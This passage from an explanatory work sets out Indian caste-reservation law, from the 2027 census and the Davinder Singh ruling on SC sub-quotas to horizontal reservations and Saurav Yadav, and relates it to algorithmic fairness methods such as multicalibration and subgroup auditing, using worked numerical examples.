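The 2027 census will ask everyone's caste, but people who are neither SC nor ST will answer in their own words (Sharma 2026, *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*). A 2011 survey that used the same method collected about 4.6 million different answers, and the government later told the Supreme Court that it could not use them. J. K. Bajaj, a member of the Rohini Commission, expects the same result again and doubts that AI can clean up the data, because a name such as Modi refers to different communities in different regions (Nair 2026, *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*).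 A model that is also given the district and the language should resolve many such cases. Bajaj's other objection, that census officials have no legal power to merge two entries once an enumerator has recorded them, is harder to overcome.

### From Chinnaiah to Davinder Singh

States had been dividing SC quotas as well. In 2000, after a state commission found that some Scheduled Castes were missing out on college places and public jobs, Andhra Pradesh passed a law that split its 15 per cent quota among four groups of castes, giving them 1, 7, 6 and 1 per cent. In *E. V. Chinnaiah v. State of Andhra Pradesh* (2004), five judges of the Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down. Justice Hegde reasoned that the President's list makes the Scheduled Castes a single class that only Parliament may alter. In his view, a state could decide whether to reserve posts for that class but could not divide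 them among groups within it. He limited the earlier reasoning about goldsmiths and stone-cutters to OBCs.

In 2006 the High Court for Punjab and Haryana applied *Chinnaiah* and struck down both states' divisions of their SC quotas. Punjab had offered half of its quota to Balmikis and Mazhabi Sikhs since 1975. Haryana had divided its quota in 1994, half for the Chamars and a few related castes and half for the other 36 castes. Punjab enacted its rule as a statute within months, and the High Court struck that down in 2010. The state's appeal reached seven judges of the Supreme Court, who overruled *Chinnaiah* by six votes to one in *Davinder Singh* on 1 August 2024.

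Chief Justice Chandrachud started from the right to equality in Article 14, which requires the State to treat people alike only if they are alike in the respect that matters to the law in question. A group may be homogeneous for one purpose but not for another. Everyone on the President's list is alike in being eligible for SC benefits, but they are not necessarily equally disadvantaged. If the class is not homogeneous for the purpose of the quota, a state may divide it by a clear criterion, subject to the same test of purpose that the salary rule failed in *Rohith Nathan*. The list counts some castes as Scheduled Castes only in particular localities, and Chandrachud took this as one sign that the class was not homogeneous.

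A state that divides the quota must produce evidence that the subgroup is more backward than the rest of the Scheduled Castes and that it is inadequately represented in public jobs. Courts can review both findings. Representation must be effective as well as numerical, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Sub-Classification Within Reserved Categories*. If two subgroups each hold 50 of a department's 100 posts but one holds all ten senior posts, they are equally represented overall but not at the senior level. Group constraints on algorithms usually count positions as if they were interchangeable, so an algorithm could satisfy them while sending one subgroup to the worst colleges or the lowest grades.

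Justice Trivedi dissented. She accepted that dividing the quota does not by itself add a caste to the President's list or remove one. But she argued that the list gives all its members a single special status, and that a state that prefers some of them is tampering with the list, which Article 341 allows only Parliament to change. She also objected that an earlier bench had reopened a settled decision without proper reasons.

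The majority has the better reading of the text, because Article 341 covers who is on the list and does not mention how large a share anyone gets. But Trivedi's position has a practical advantage. Dividing the Scheduled Castes creates winners and losers among a state's voters, and letting only Parliament do it keeps the decision away from the politicians who would gain most from favouring the larger castes. Under the majority's approach, courts must catch such favouritism by examining the evidence.

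### Four ways to divide a quota

Chandrachud distinguished two models. In the *preferential* model, seats that the favoured subgroup cannot fill go to other Scheduled Castes. In the *exclusive* model, those seats are carried over to the next year for the same subgroup. Either model can cover the whole SC quota or only a fixed part of it. The table applies all four variants to a hypothetical quota of 20 seats, assuming that the other castes have plenty of eligible members. In the variants that cover only part of the quota, that part is ten seats and the other castes get the remaining ten.

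| Variant | 4 eligible applicants from the weaker castes | 25 eligible applicants from the weaker castes | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call on all 20 seats | 4 weaker, 16 others | 20 weaker, 0 others | No |
| First call on 10 seats | 4 weaker, 16 others | 10 weaker, 10 others | Yes |
| 10 seats held exclusively | 4 weaker, 10 others, 6 empty | 10 weaker, 10 others | Yes |
| All 20 seats held exclusively | 4 weaker, 0 others, 16 empty | 20 weaker, 0 others | No |

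The two unlawful variants can leave the other castes with no seats in a given year. That would in effect remove them from the President's list for that year, which only Parliament can do. This reasoning rules out little more than complete exclusion. A state that gave the weaker castes 19 of the 20 seats would not completely exclude any caste, so the other castes must rely on the requirement of evidence for protection.

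The choice between the lawful variants depends on why the seats are empty. If the weaker castes will soon have more qualified candidates, holding six seats back lets those candidates compete for them later. If not, the exclusive model leaves vacant jobs that other Scheduled Caste applicants could have done, and the preferential model seems the better default.

Chandrachud also held that a single caste can be a class, so a state may give one caste its own share if the evidence supports it. But a state may never give every caste its own seats. Castes that are similarly backward have to share, because no relevant difference between them justifies separate treatment. There may also be too few seats to go around. Karnataka, for example, lists 101 Scheduled Castes, but a recruitment of 100 posts there has only 15 SC seats.

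### What the states have done since

Punjab needed no new law, because its 2006 statute already uses the preferential model for half of the SC quota. Haryana went back to a division much like its old one in November 2024. Telangana's law took effect on 14 April 2025, and Andhra Pradesh divided its quota by ordinance the same month.

| State | SC quota | How the state divides it |
|---|---|---|
| Punjab | 25% | Balmikis and Mazhabi Sikhs have first call on half |
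| Haryana | 20% | Half for 36 "deprived" castes, half for the others |
| Telangana | 15% | 1% for 15 castes, 9% for 18 and 5% for 26 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 15% | 1% for 12 castes, 6.5% for 18 and 7.5% for 29 |
| Karnataka | 15% | 5.25%, 5.25% and 4.5% for three groups |

Andhra Pradesh now divides its quota in shares close to the 1, 7, 6 and 1 per cent that the Court rejected in 2004. Telangana's smallest group has about 3 per cent of the state's SC population and nearly 7 per cent of the SC quota, so the state did not divide the quota strictly in proportion to population.

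Karnataka's division has changed several times. According to South First's *Karnataka finalises internal reservation formula for SCs, govt recruitment to begin soon* (2026), a retired judge, H. N. Nagamohan Das, surveyed the state's castes in mid-2025 and recommended five groups, including a separate 1 per cent for nomadic castes. The government reduced the five groups to three, giving 6 per cent to the Madigas and related castes, 6 per cent to the Holeyas and related castes, and 5 per cent to the remaining 63 castes, called Category C. Four castes in Category C are much stronger competitors than the rest, so the new division recreated within that group the problem it was supposed to solve.

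The Karnataka Legislative Council's *The Karnataka Scheduled Castes (Sub-Classification) Bill, 2025* (2025) addresses this problem by reserving at least one in every five Category C posts for the other 59 castes. The four castes can take these posts only if no eligible candidate from the 59 is available. Because Category C receives 5 per cent of all posts, the 59 castes' share is at least 1 per cent, as much as the judge had recommended for the nomadic castes. The Bill also lets members of three castes with ambiguous names, such as Adi Karnataka, choose either of the two larger categories.

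These shares added up to 17 per cent, the enlarged SC quota that put the state over the 50 per cent ceiling. The High Court stopped the state from recruiting on that basis in October 2025. In April 2026 the cabinet cut the three shares to fit the old quota of 15 per cent, and Careers360's *Karnataka govt orders implementation of internal reservation among SCs* (2026) reported that the state had ordered recruitment to restart under the new formula. The High Court's ruling of October 2026 therefore removed the extra 2 per cent without changing the division. In November the state said it would ask the Prime Minister for Ninth Schedule protection for the larger quota, according to Outlook India's *Karnataka To Ask PM Modi For Ninth Schedule Shield* (2026).

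Small shares are also hard to turn into whole posts. Karnataka needs 400 vacancies for its percentages to yield whole numbers of posts (21, 21 and 18), and Andhra Pradesh needs 200. A department that hires eight people has only one SC seat, which it can't divide among subgroups. Indian officials handle this with a roster, a numbered sequence that assigns each successive vacancy to a category, so that hiring matches the shares over many rounds even when a single round is too small to do so.

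### Fairness gerrymandering

A constraint on OBCs as a whole can be met despite the skew that the Rohini Commission found, or when a quota mostly serves the richest fifth. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this failure after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit one party. Their examples mostly concern combinations of traits such as race and sex, but the point applies equally to castes within a category.

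They proposed to impose the constraint on a very large collection of subgroups at once. Let s be the selection rate for all applicants, s(h) the rate for subgroup h, and w(h) the subgroup's share of the applicants. For selection-rate parity, every subgroup in the collection must satisfy

w(h) × |s(h) − s| ≤ γ

where γ is a small tolerance. Multiplying by w(h) stops the algorithm from chasing accidents in tiny subgroups, but it also excuses real exclusion.

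Suppose 10,000 members of a category apply for 500 places, so s is 5 per cent, and the designer sets γ at 0.002. A caste with 200 applicants gets no places, although its proportional share would be ten. Its score is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, which is below γ, so it passes. Fifteen such castes would each pass, but together they have 3,000 applicants and a score of 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, more than seven times the tolerance. An auditor catches the exclusion only if the collection includes the fifteen castes combined as one subgroup.

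There are too many possible combinations to check them all, so Kearns and colleagues set up training as a game between two programs. The learner proposes a decision rule, and the auditor searches for the subgroup that the rule treats worst. The learner then adjusts the rule, and they repeat this until the auditor finds no serious violation. Kearns and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the auditor's search is as hard as a general learning problem with no known efficient solution. In practice the auditor uses a fast approximate search, which can miss a subgroup.

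### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem through the score instead of the selection. A score is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 70 per cent chance of success, about 70 per cent succeed. A score can be calibrated for a category as a whole while overrating the goldsmiths in it and underrating the stone-cutters. Multicalibration requires the score to be calibrated, within a tolerance, for every subgroup in a large collection.

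To achieve it, the program looks for a subgroup and a score level at which the actual success rate differs from the score by some amount Δ, shifts those people's scores by Δ to match, and looks again. If they are a fraction w of the population, each shift reduces the average squared error by w × Δ². That error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(wΔ²) shifts. If the program ignores gaps under 0.1 and sets of people under 1 per cent of the population, it must stop within 10,000 shifts. Because every shift makes the score more accurate, this kind of fairness to subgroups does not reduce accuracy on the data the program learns from.

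In the earlier example of an exam that subtracts d marks from some applicants, multicalibration estimates d separately for each subgroup and adds it back. It cannot do this for a subgroup that never wins a place, because nobody has seen its members perform. It also doesn't distribute places. If bad schooling meant that the stone-cutters really would struggle in the job, a perfectly multicalibrated score would still rank them last. A sub-quota gives them posts anyway, for reasons unrelated to the score's accuracy.

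Multicalibration post-processing may also be unnecessary for many models. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) found in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that models whose scores were already well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated for subgroups too. Post-processing helped mainly with models that were badly calibrated to begin with. But such tests need subgroups large enough to measure, and the smallest Indian castes would be too small.

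### What small samples do

To estimate the success rates of K subgroups to within ε, all at the same time and with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough for each subgroup to contain n people, where

n = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating one subgroup's rate to within five percentage points at 95 per cent confidence requires 738 people. With a thousand subgroups, each needs 2,119 people, which is less than three times as many. Small subgroups are the bigger problem, because with 50 people the formula guarantees an estimate of a single subgroup's rate only to within 19 points.

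A model can also satisfy a subgroup constraint by memorising the few examples it has. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained image classifiers to do well on their worst group. In one data set the smallest group had 56 of 4,795 training images. A large network could get almost all of them right in training and still do badly on new images from that group, unless the researchers penalised complexity heavily or stopped training early. An institution that checks its subgroup constraint only on the training data would miss this failure.

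Pooling is the usual answer to small samples, and the Supreme Court's rule that similarly backward castes must share a quota has the same effect. Fifteen castes of 50 people each are too small to measure one by one, but together they have 750 people, enough for the five-point margin. Pooling helps only if the castes are alike, because the average hides a caste that is much better off than the others, as Karnataka discovered with Category C.

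### How to choose the subgroups

Designers find subgroups in several ways. The simplest is to check combinations of recorded traits, but this misses groups defined by traits nobody recorded. Kearns and colleagues let an auditor search a family of rules for defining groups. Other programs look for clusters of similar cases, named or not, on which a model makes unusually many errors. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses no group labels and protects every possible group above a minimum size. All these methods choose subgroups by the size of the disparity and the number of people affected.

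*Davinder Singh* requires a state to show that a subgroup is under-represented and socially backward, and to name a criterion that people can understand. A cluster that a program defines by a weighted sum of age, postcode and typing speed would fail, however large the disparity it faced.

The Rohini Commission's approach was closer to the algorithmic one. It proposed grouping castes by the benefits they had received, not by social status or traditional occupation. The economist P. N. Sankaran criticised this in Forward Press' *Rohini Commission's consultations yield only cosmetic corrections*, and one of his reasons was a good statistical one. A caste of 2,000 people that won no places in a few years may just have been unlucky, and if it is otherwise well off, it would be put in the most protected group by mistake. A grouping based on benefits alone would probably also fall short of the standard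 in *Davinder Singh*, if courts applied it to OBCs.

The Court's method has the opposite weakness, because somebody must first propose the subgroup. The Madigas of Andhra Pradesh, a large caste, had campaigned for their own share since 1994. Karnataka's nomadic castes are small and scattered, and the government dropped the separate quota that its own adviser had recommended for them. A program's search for the largest shortfall would not depend on how many votes a group had.

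The two methods work well in sequence. A designer can have a program search half of the data for subgroups that the algorithm treats badly and test each candidate on the other half, which removes most of those flagged by chance. People who know the field can then ask whether each remaining shortfall has a cause that the institution ought to correct, and record that cause. Their answers will change over time, since a constraint that works makes its subgroup less disadvantaged. Karnataka's Bill requires the government to send new data to a state commission, which can recommend different shares.

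## A flawed selection procedure and its repair: Anil Kumar Gupta (1995) and Saurav Yadav (2020)

Nobody belongs to more than one of the four reserved categories, so each person counts towards at most one quota. Women, disabled people and former soldiers are found in all four categories and in the general category, and guarantees for them have to work inside the caste quotas. For twenty-five years, many Indian courts enforced a way of combining these guarantees with the quotas that gave posts to general-category women ahead of SC and OBC women with higher marks.

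### Guarantees that cut across the categories

The judges in *Indra Sawhney* called these guarantees horizontal reservations, because they cut across the vertical quotas for castes and tribes. National law reserves 4 per cent of posts for disabled people in this way. Sönmez and Yenmez (2021), in *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary*, list horizontal quotas for women in eight states, from 30 per cent in Rajasthan to 35 per cent in Bihar.

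A horizontal reservation is a minimum, so women selected on their score count towards it. In *Rajesh Kumar Daria v. Rajasthan Public Service Commission* (2007), the Supreme Court gave the example of 19 SC posts, four of which must go to women. Officials list the 19 highest-scoring SC candidates. If four or more of them are women, the list stays as it is. If only two are, officials add the two next-highest-scoring SC women and remove two people from the bottom of the list.

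The Rajasthan commission instead filled the women's posts last. It had 59 open posts, at least 11 of them for women, and the 59 highest scorers included exactly 11 women. It took the top 48, who included all 11, and then added another 11 women without counting those already selected toward the minimum, which made 22. If it had chosen the 11 best women first and then the 48 best of everyone else, it would have ended up with the correct list.

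### The procedure of 1995

The Supreme Court of India's *Anil Kumar Gupta, Etc. vs. State of Uttar Pradesh and Ors* (1995) arose from medical admissions in Uttar Pradesh. The state had 746 seats and reserved 15 per cent of them, or 112, horizontally for five groups, such as disabled people and the children of soldiers who had died or been disabled in war. It filled these seats first and took 110 of them from the open category. That left 263 of the 373 open seats for everyone else, and candidates who had missed out went to court.

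Justice Jeevan Reddy, who had written the main opinion in *Indra Sawhney*, laid down the order that officials should follow:

1. Fill the open seats by score.
2. Fill each vertical quota by score.
3. Count the members of the horizontal groups on these lists. If there are too few, add the missing number "against their respective social reservation categories" and remove the same number of other people from those categories.

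He also advised governments to divide each horizontal quota among the vertical categories. Of the 112 special seats, 56 would then go to the open list and 30 to the OBC list, and officials would apply step 3 to each list separately. If only ten eligible special candidates applied for the 30 OBC seats, other OBC applicants would get the remaining 20. Under an undivided quota, officials would instead have to find 20 more special candidates for the open list. The Court called the divided form "compartmentalised", and the vast majority of Indian institutions now use it. The judges left the existing admissions alone and told the state to create 34 extra seats.

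The problem came from the phrase "respective social reservation categories". Because an SC woman's category is SC, many courts concluded that she could fill a woman's place on the SC list but not on the open list, unless her score had already put her on the open list at step 1.

The judges in 1995 probably did not intend this restriction. Of the 2,130 applicants from the special groups, nine had declared themselves OBC and none SC or ST, so the question of how to treat an SC woman hardly arose. When the judges awarded the 34 extra seats, they also forbade any distinction by social status among candidates on the open list. Sönmez and Yenmez treat the restriction as part of the Court's procedure because courts enforced it as such, but they note that the Supreme Court later attributed it to a misreading of the 1995 judgment.

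### Five applicants for three seats

Suppose there are two open seats, one of which must go to a woman, and one SC seat. The table compares the 1995 rule, as these courts understood it, with the rule that replaced it.

| Applicant | Score | 1995 rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, general man | 95 | Open seat | Open seat |
| B, general man | 90 | No seat | No seat |
| E, SC man | 88 | SC seat | SC seat |
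| C, SC woman | 85 | No seat | Open seat |
| D, general woman | 80 | Open seat | No seat |

Under the 1995 rule, A and B first take the open seats and E takes the SC seat. Neither A nor B is a woman, so officials replace B with a woman. They may consider only general-category women, so they choose D. C does not get a seat, even though she scored five marks more than D and belongs to a group that the Constitution singles out for help.

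C has what economists call *justified envy* of D. An applicant without a seat has justified envy of someone who holds one if the applicant is eligible for that seat, has a higher score, and could take it without leaving a guaranteed place unfilled. B outscores D by ten marks but has no justified envy of her, because if he took her seat there would be no woman in the open seats.

C could have won by hiding her caste. Officials would have treated her as a general-category woman and preferred her 85 to D's 80. A rule is *incentive compatible* if nobody who wins by concealing a category or a horizontal group would lose by declaring it. The 1995 rule fails this condition. Concealment is also risky. If D had scored 87 and E had not applied, C would have won the SC seat by declaring her caste and no seat by hiding it. According to Sönmez and Yenmez, the economists Aygün and Bó first formulated both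 conditions in a study of Brazilian college admissions.

The repair lets women of every category compete for the women's places on the open list. Officials choose the highest-scoring women for those places, fill the remaining open seats by score, and then do the same within each reserved category among the applicants not yet selected. Sönmez and Yenmez call this the *two-step minimum guarantee* rule. Their formula for the open list under the 1995 rule starts from general-category applicants plus any reserved-category members whose scores already put them on the list. The repaired formula starts from all applicants and is otherwise unchanged. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez 2023) presents this as one of several examples of a general method, changing only the part of an institution that defeats its purpose.

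Sönmez and Yenmez prove that some general-category applicants who would have won under the old rule can lose under the repaired one, but no general-category applicant who would have lost under the old rule can win under the repaired one. If each reserved category has enough applicants, the reserved categories together win at least as many seats as before, although one can lose a seat to another. The dispute was therefore about real jobs, and D has as much reason to go to court over the repaired rule as C had over the old one.

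### Two decades of conflicting judgments

In June 2021, Sönmez and Yenmez searched Indian Kanoon, a free search engine for Indian law, and found 2,067 Supreme Court and High Court cases related to horizontal reservation. The search counted cases containing a phrase, and the fault in the 1995 rule did not cause all of them. The judgments they describe in detail are better evidence of the confusion.

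In March 2013, the Rajasthan High Court decided 120 petitions together. It told the state to stop giving women's posts in the open category to women from reserved categories, even those higher on the merit list. In July, the same court rejected the same complaint from a general-category woman because it could not see what grievance she had. She stood 184th on the merit list, and the last OBC woman appointed stood 125th.

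The Bombay High Court also ruled both ways. Asha Gholap, an SC woman, had applied for one of 23 pharmacist posts. Three of the ten open posts were set aside for women, and two women with lower marks than hers had been selected. One post was set aside for SC candidates, but none specifically for SC women. The court decided for her in 2016 but dismissed a very similar petition the following year.

Sönmez and Yenmez call the ruling for Gholap erroneous because the Supreme Court's procedure, as they read it, allowed the result that the judges in her case rejected. Lower courts had to choose between following that procedure and serving the purpose of the reservation.

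The Uttar Pradesh government applied the better rule when it recruited more than 4,000 police officers, letting women of every category take the open women's posts. The Allahabad High Court held in 2016 that the state had "played fraud" on the Constitution, and rejected the state's appeal four months later. The appeal judges objected in part that the state's method crossed the 50 per cent ceiling, but that ceiling applies only to vertical quotas, and any woman may compete for a woman's post in the open category.

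Shantabai Doiphode's case, decided by the Bombay High Court in 2020, shows how the procedure gave applicants a reason not to declare a reserved category. Three women were shortlisted for two open posts for women. The top scorer was SC but had applied as an open candidate, and she got one of the posts. Doiphode had the second-highest marks, but the authorities rejected her because she had declared her reserved category. The court held that this reason had no basis in law.

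Some applicants in Maharashtra did hide their category, but it did not help them. Officials asked two of them for their school-leaving certificates, found their caste there, and refused to consider them for the open posts guaranteed to horizontal groups. In 2017, a senior state official instructed the recruiting commission not to recommend any reserved-category woman for an open post, even if she had applied as an open candidate. In another Maharashtra case, an applicant declared a category that had three reserved posts, and the authorities withdrew them after the application. The applicant had given up any guaranteed place in the open category and gained nothing.

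### Gujarat and Saurav Yadav

On 5 August 2020, in *Tamannaben Ashokbhai Desai v. Shital Amrutlal Nishar*, the Gujarat High Court set out a correct method with an example of 100 posts. In the example, 51 posts are open, 17 of them reserved for women, and 12 are reserved for SC candidates, four of them for women. Officials first list the 51 highest scorers of any category. If the list has only ten women, they replace the seven lowest-ranked men with the next seven women on the merit list, whose "category does not matter". The open list is then final. Officials draw up the SC list from the remaining candidates, including any SC men removed from the open list, and adjust it in the same way if it has fewer than four women.

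The Gujarat judges reasoned that limiting open women's posts to general-category women would create a quota for people who are not backward. They compared such a quota to the communal order that the Supreme Court struck down in *Champakam Dorairajan* in 1951.

That December, the Supreme Court of India decided the same question in *Saurav Yadav & Ors. Versus State of Uttar Pradesh & Ors* (2020), which concerned the recruitment of 41,610 police constables that began in 2013. Any man who scored above the open cut-off of 313.616 got an open post, whatever his category. But the state gave the last 188 open posts for women only to general-category applicants, down to a score of 274.8928. Sonam Tomar, an OBC woman who scored 276.5949, got no post. She was one of 21 OBC women who had beaten that cut-off. The state replied that OBC women already had more posts than their own quota required, and that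 it was obeying the Allahabad High Court.

Justice Lalit's opinion contrasted the approach of the High Courts of Rajasthan, Bombay, Uttarakhand and Gujarat with that of Allahabad and Madhya Pradesh. All of these courts agreed that a reserved-category member could win an open post on score. Allahabad and Madhya Pradesh applied that principle when filling the open list, but not when checking whether the list had enough women. The Supreme Court held that they were wrong and called the Gujarat High Court's steps the "correct and appropriate procedure", though it left governments free to design their own. According to SCC Online, Justice Bhat added in a separate opinion that reservations are not rigid "slots" that confine people to their own category.

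The state had to offer jobs to every OBC woman who had scored above 274.8928, and the general-category women already appointed kept theirs. As in 1995, the Court corrected the mistake by adding posts instead of taking them away from anyone. The Madhya Pradesh High Court (2022) has since accepted that a Supreme Court decision of December 2021, which quoted *Saurav Yadav*, settled the matter.

### Four axioms and one rule

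Sönmez and Yenmez turned the Court's requirements into axioms, which are conditions that a selection rule must meet for every possible set of applicants. They first need a count of the guaranteed places that a list fills. Suppose one vertical category guarantees h(t) places to horizontal group t. A list S for that category fills

F(S) = Σ min(number of members of t in S, h(t)),

where the sum runs over the horizontal groups. The open list in the example guarantees one place to a woman, so F is 1 if it contains one woman, still 1 if it contains two, and 0 if it contains none.

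The four axioms are as follows.

- *Non-wastefulness*: no seat stays empty while someone eligible for it has no seat.
- *Maximal accommodation of horizontal reservations*: nobody without a seat could raise F by joining a list for which they are eligible.
- *No justified envy*: a person on a list may score lower than an eligible applicant without a seat only if swapping the two would reduce F.
- *Compliance with vertical reservations*: a member of a reserved category takes a reserved seat only if the open seats are full and the member has no claim to one, either on score or by helping to fill a horizontal guarantee.

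With the five applicants above, three outcomes that officials might consider each fail exactly one axiom.

| Open seats | SC seat | Axiom that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Empty | Non-wastefulness |
| A and B | E | Maximal accommodation |
| A and D | E | No justified envy |
| A and C | E | None |

Compliance with vertical reservations matters when the scores change slightly. Suppose C and E exchange marks, so that C has 88 and E has 85. If officials fill the SC seat before they check the open list for women, they give that seat to C. They then find no woman in the open seats and replace B with D. Every seat is full, a woman holds an open seat, and E has no justified envy of D, because without D no woman would hold an open seat.

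But C could have taken the woman's place on the open list, which would have left the SC seat for E. Officials who finish the open list first select A, C and E. In *Saurav Yadav*, the Court discussed a similar case involving a Scheduled Tribe woman and said officials must move her to the open list and give her reserved post to someone on the tribe's waiting list.

Sönmez and Yenmez prove that if nobody belongs to more than one horizontal group, the two-step minimum guarantee rule is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The Supreme Court said that it was leaving the choice of procedure to the authorities, but the theorem implies that only this rule meets the Court's requirements, at least when horizontal groups do not overlap. Sönmez and Yenmez also prove that the rule is incentive compatible, so C can declare her caste without risk.

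### Finding the fault before anyone applies

Each part of the 1995 rule has a sensible purpose. Open seats go to the highest scorers, women have a minimum share, SC applicants have a quota, and the adjustment for women doesn't change the balance between categories. But the combination harmed people who belonged to two protected groups. An auditor who counted women and SC appointees separately could have found both minimums satisfied.

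Testing the 1995 rule against the axioms on small cases would have caught the fault. In the three-seat example, five ranked applicants, each a man or a woman and either SC or general, have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations of gender and category. The rule produces justified envy in 22 of them. In another 48, both open seats go to men while an SC woman gets no seat. A computer can check all 1,024 almost instantly, before the institution accepts any applications. The programmer only needs to state that nobody should lose a seat to a lower scorer without a reason the rules recognise, and does not need to foresee the problem of SC women.

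Such a test detects only violations of the axioms on its list. When C and E exchange marks, for example, a procedure that unfairly excludes E would still pass a test for empty seats, unfilled guarantees and justified envy. Uttar Pradesh and the Allahabad judges also disagreed about whether the envy was justified at all, and people have to settle that question before they can write the test.

Incentive compatibility is useful to anyone who audits an algorithm, because if declaring a group can lose an applicant the job, some members will not declare it, and the institution's figures on how that group fares will be wrong. The Maharashtra officials got around concealment by checking school records for caste, and Sönmez and Yenmez point out that surnames often reveal it too. A model could likewise infer group membership from names on a large scale, so applicants are safer under a rule that gives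 them no reason to hide it.

### Someone who belongs to two horizontal groups

A disabled woman belongs to two horizontal groups, and Indian law does not specify whether she counts towards both guarantees or only one. Suppose there are two open seats and four general-category applicants, with one place guaranteed to a woman and one to a disabled person.

| Applicant | Score | Seat if a person counts for every group | Seat if a person counts once |
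|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 90 | Yes | No |
| Disabled woman | 85 | Yes | Yes |
| Woman | 80 | No | Yes |
| Disabled man | 75 | No | No |

If the disabled woman counts for both groups, she meets both guarantees and the top scorer takes the other seat. If she counts only toward the disability guarantee, the second woman takes the other seat to meet the women's guarantee.

Counting her twice means that if she withdraws, the man with 90 loses his seat, even though he has one fewer competitor. Without her, officials can meet both guarantees only by choosing the woman with 80 and the disabled man with 75. When several institutions compete for the same applicants, effects like this can make a stable allocation impossible, meaning that under any allocation, some applicants and institutions would rather match with each other than accept it.

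Counting her once avoids this problem but makes the result depend on which group officials fill first. Suppose the disabled man does not apply. Officials who start with women put the disabled woman in the women's place, find nobody for the disability place, and give the other seat to the man with 90. Officials who start with disability put her in the disability place and give the women's place to the woman with 80. The first order leaves the disability place unfilled even though both guarantees could have been met.

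Sönmez and Yenmez solve this by waiting until the end to fix anyone's group. At each step, their rule picks the highest scorer who would increase the number of guaranteed places the list can fill, reassigning earlier picks between groups where that helps. It then fills the remaining seats by score. They prove that, when each person counts once, this is the only rule that satisfies the four axioms. They prefer counting once partly because it makes the calculation easy and partly because many recruitment notices already announce a number of posts for each combination of category and group.

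That preference suits groups that partly overlap, such as women and disabled people, but works less well when one group lies wholly inside another. The 2016 disability law reserves 4 per cent of posts for disabled people, including 1 per cent for people who are blind or have low vision and 1 per cent for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. Tamil Nadu reserves posts for poor widows within its quota for women. Aygün and Turhan (2019, revised November 2026) study these nested groups in *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations*.

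They point out that counting each person toward only one quota changes what the disability law requires. With 100 posts, and leaving the deaf quota aside, the law asks for four disabled appointees, at least one of them blind. If the blind appointee counts only toward the blind quota, officials must find four more disabled people, for a total of five. This raises the quota without anyone deciding to, and a programmer who stored the two numbers as separate constraints might never notice.

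Aygün and Turhan's own rule counts each person for every group they belong to and starts with the innermost groups. It chooses the best blind applicants, counts them towards the disability quota, and fills the rest of that quota with other disabled applicants. The remaining posts go to the highest scorers. Aygün and Turhan prove that this gives the best list on merit among all those that meet the guarantees, in the sense that its top scorer does at least as well as the top scorer on any other such list, its second at least as well as the second, and so on down.

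Merit is not the only aim, though, and counting each applicant toward only one group can select more disabled people. Suppose five posts include two for disabled people, one of them for a blind person. Four applicants without a disability score 90, 88, 86 and 84, two sighted disabled applicants score 80 and 78, and a blind applicant scores 70. If each applicant counts toward every group they belong to, the blind applicant is selected along with those who scored 90, 88, 86 and 80. If each counts toward only one group, the disabled applicant with 78 replaces the applicant with 86.

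Odisha requires officials to count each person toward every group they belong to, while elsewhere the recruiting authority usually decides. When one quota lies inside another, counting people this way follows the words of the law more closely. A state that wants five disabled appointees can openly set the quota at 5 per cent.

This approach depends on the groups being nested. Aygün and Turhan prove that when two groups only partly overlap, there are some combinations of quotas and applicants for which every rule that meets the guarantees without sacrificing merit unnecessarily brings back the problem of the man who loses his seat when a competitor withdraws. Women and disabled people, the two horizontal groups that Indian recruiters deal with most often, overlap in this way.

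### Minimums for combinations of groups

In 1995 the Supreme Court advised governments to divide horizontal quotas among the vertical categories to avoid administrative complications. This division creates a separate minimum for SC women, for OBC women and so on. Computer scientists call these minimums intersectional constraints and justify them on different grounds.

Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, studied people who belong to two groups that evaluators underrate and who therefore face more severe bias. They proved that setting a minimum share for each group can recover almost all the quality lost to bias when groups are separate, but only part of it when groups overlap. Adding suitable minimums for the intersections recovers almost all of the loss.

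An invented example shows how this can happen. Four general men, four general women, four SC men and four SC women apply for eight posts. In each group, the applicants' true abilities are 90, 80, 70 and 60. The exam scores general women 5 marks below their true ability, SC men 6 marks below and SC women 35 marks below.

| Rule | General men | General women | SC men | SC women | Total true ability |
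|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest marks | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 650 |
| At least 4 women and at least 4 SC | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 660 |
| At least 2 from each combination | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 680 |

The separate minimums can be met mostly with general women and SC men, whose marks are close to their true ability. The selection therefore still passes over the second-best SC woman, who is better than the third-best SC man. Only a minimum for SC women gets her selected. This result, like those for simpler quotas on biased scores, depends on the groups having similar true ability.

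Intersectional minimums are difficult to use when there are many groups. Twelve yes-or-no traits define 4,096 combinations, most of which would contain few people or none. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) address this difficulty by using measurements for each trait on its own to work out limits on how badly a system can treat any combination of groups. These limits help an auditor who lacks data on the combinations, but they are not a substitute for reserving places.

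The similar problem in India is that small recruitments have too few posts to divide. Asha Gholap's employer had only one SC post, so it could not set a separate minimum for SC women without excluding SC men altogether. Gholap benefited instead from the right to compete for the three open posts for women. A designer who sets minimums for combinations of groups should likewise let members of the smallest combinations compete for places under every larger guarantee that covers them.

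## Cut-off marks and empty reserved seats: P. V. Indiresan (2011)

In most of the examples so far, each category has enough eligible applicants to fill its quota. But Indian colleges and recruiters usually set a minimum mark, and reserved seats stay empty when too few members of a category reach it. Judges have had to decide how high the minimum may be and who can take the empty seats.

### Leave, carry forward or release

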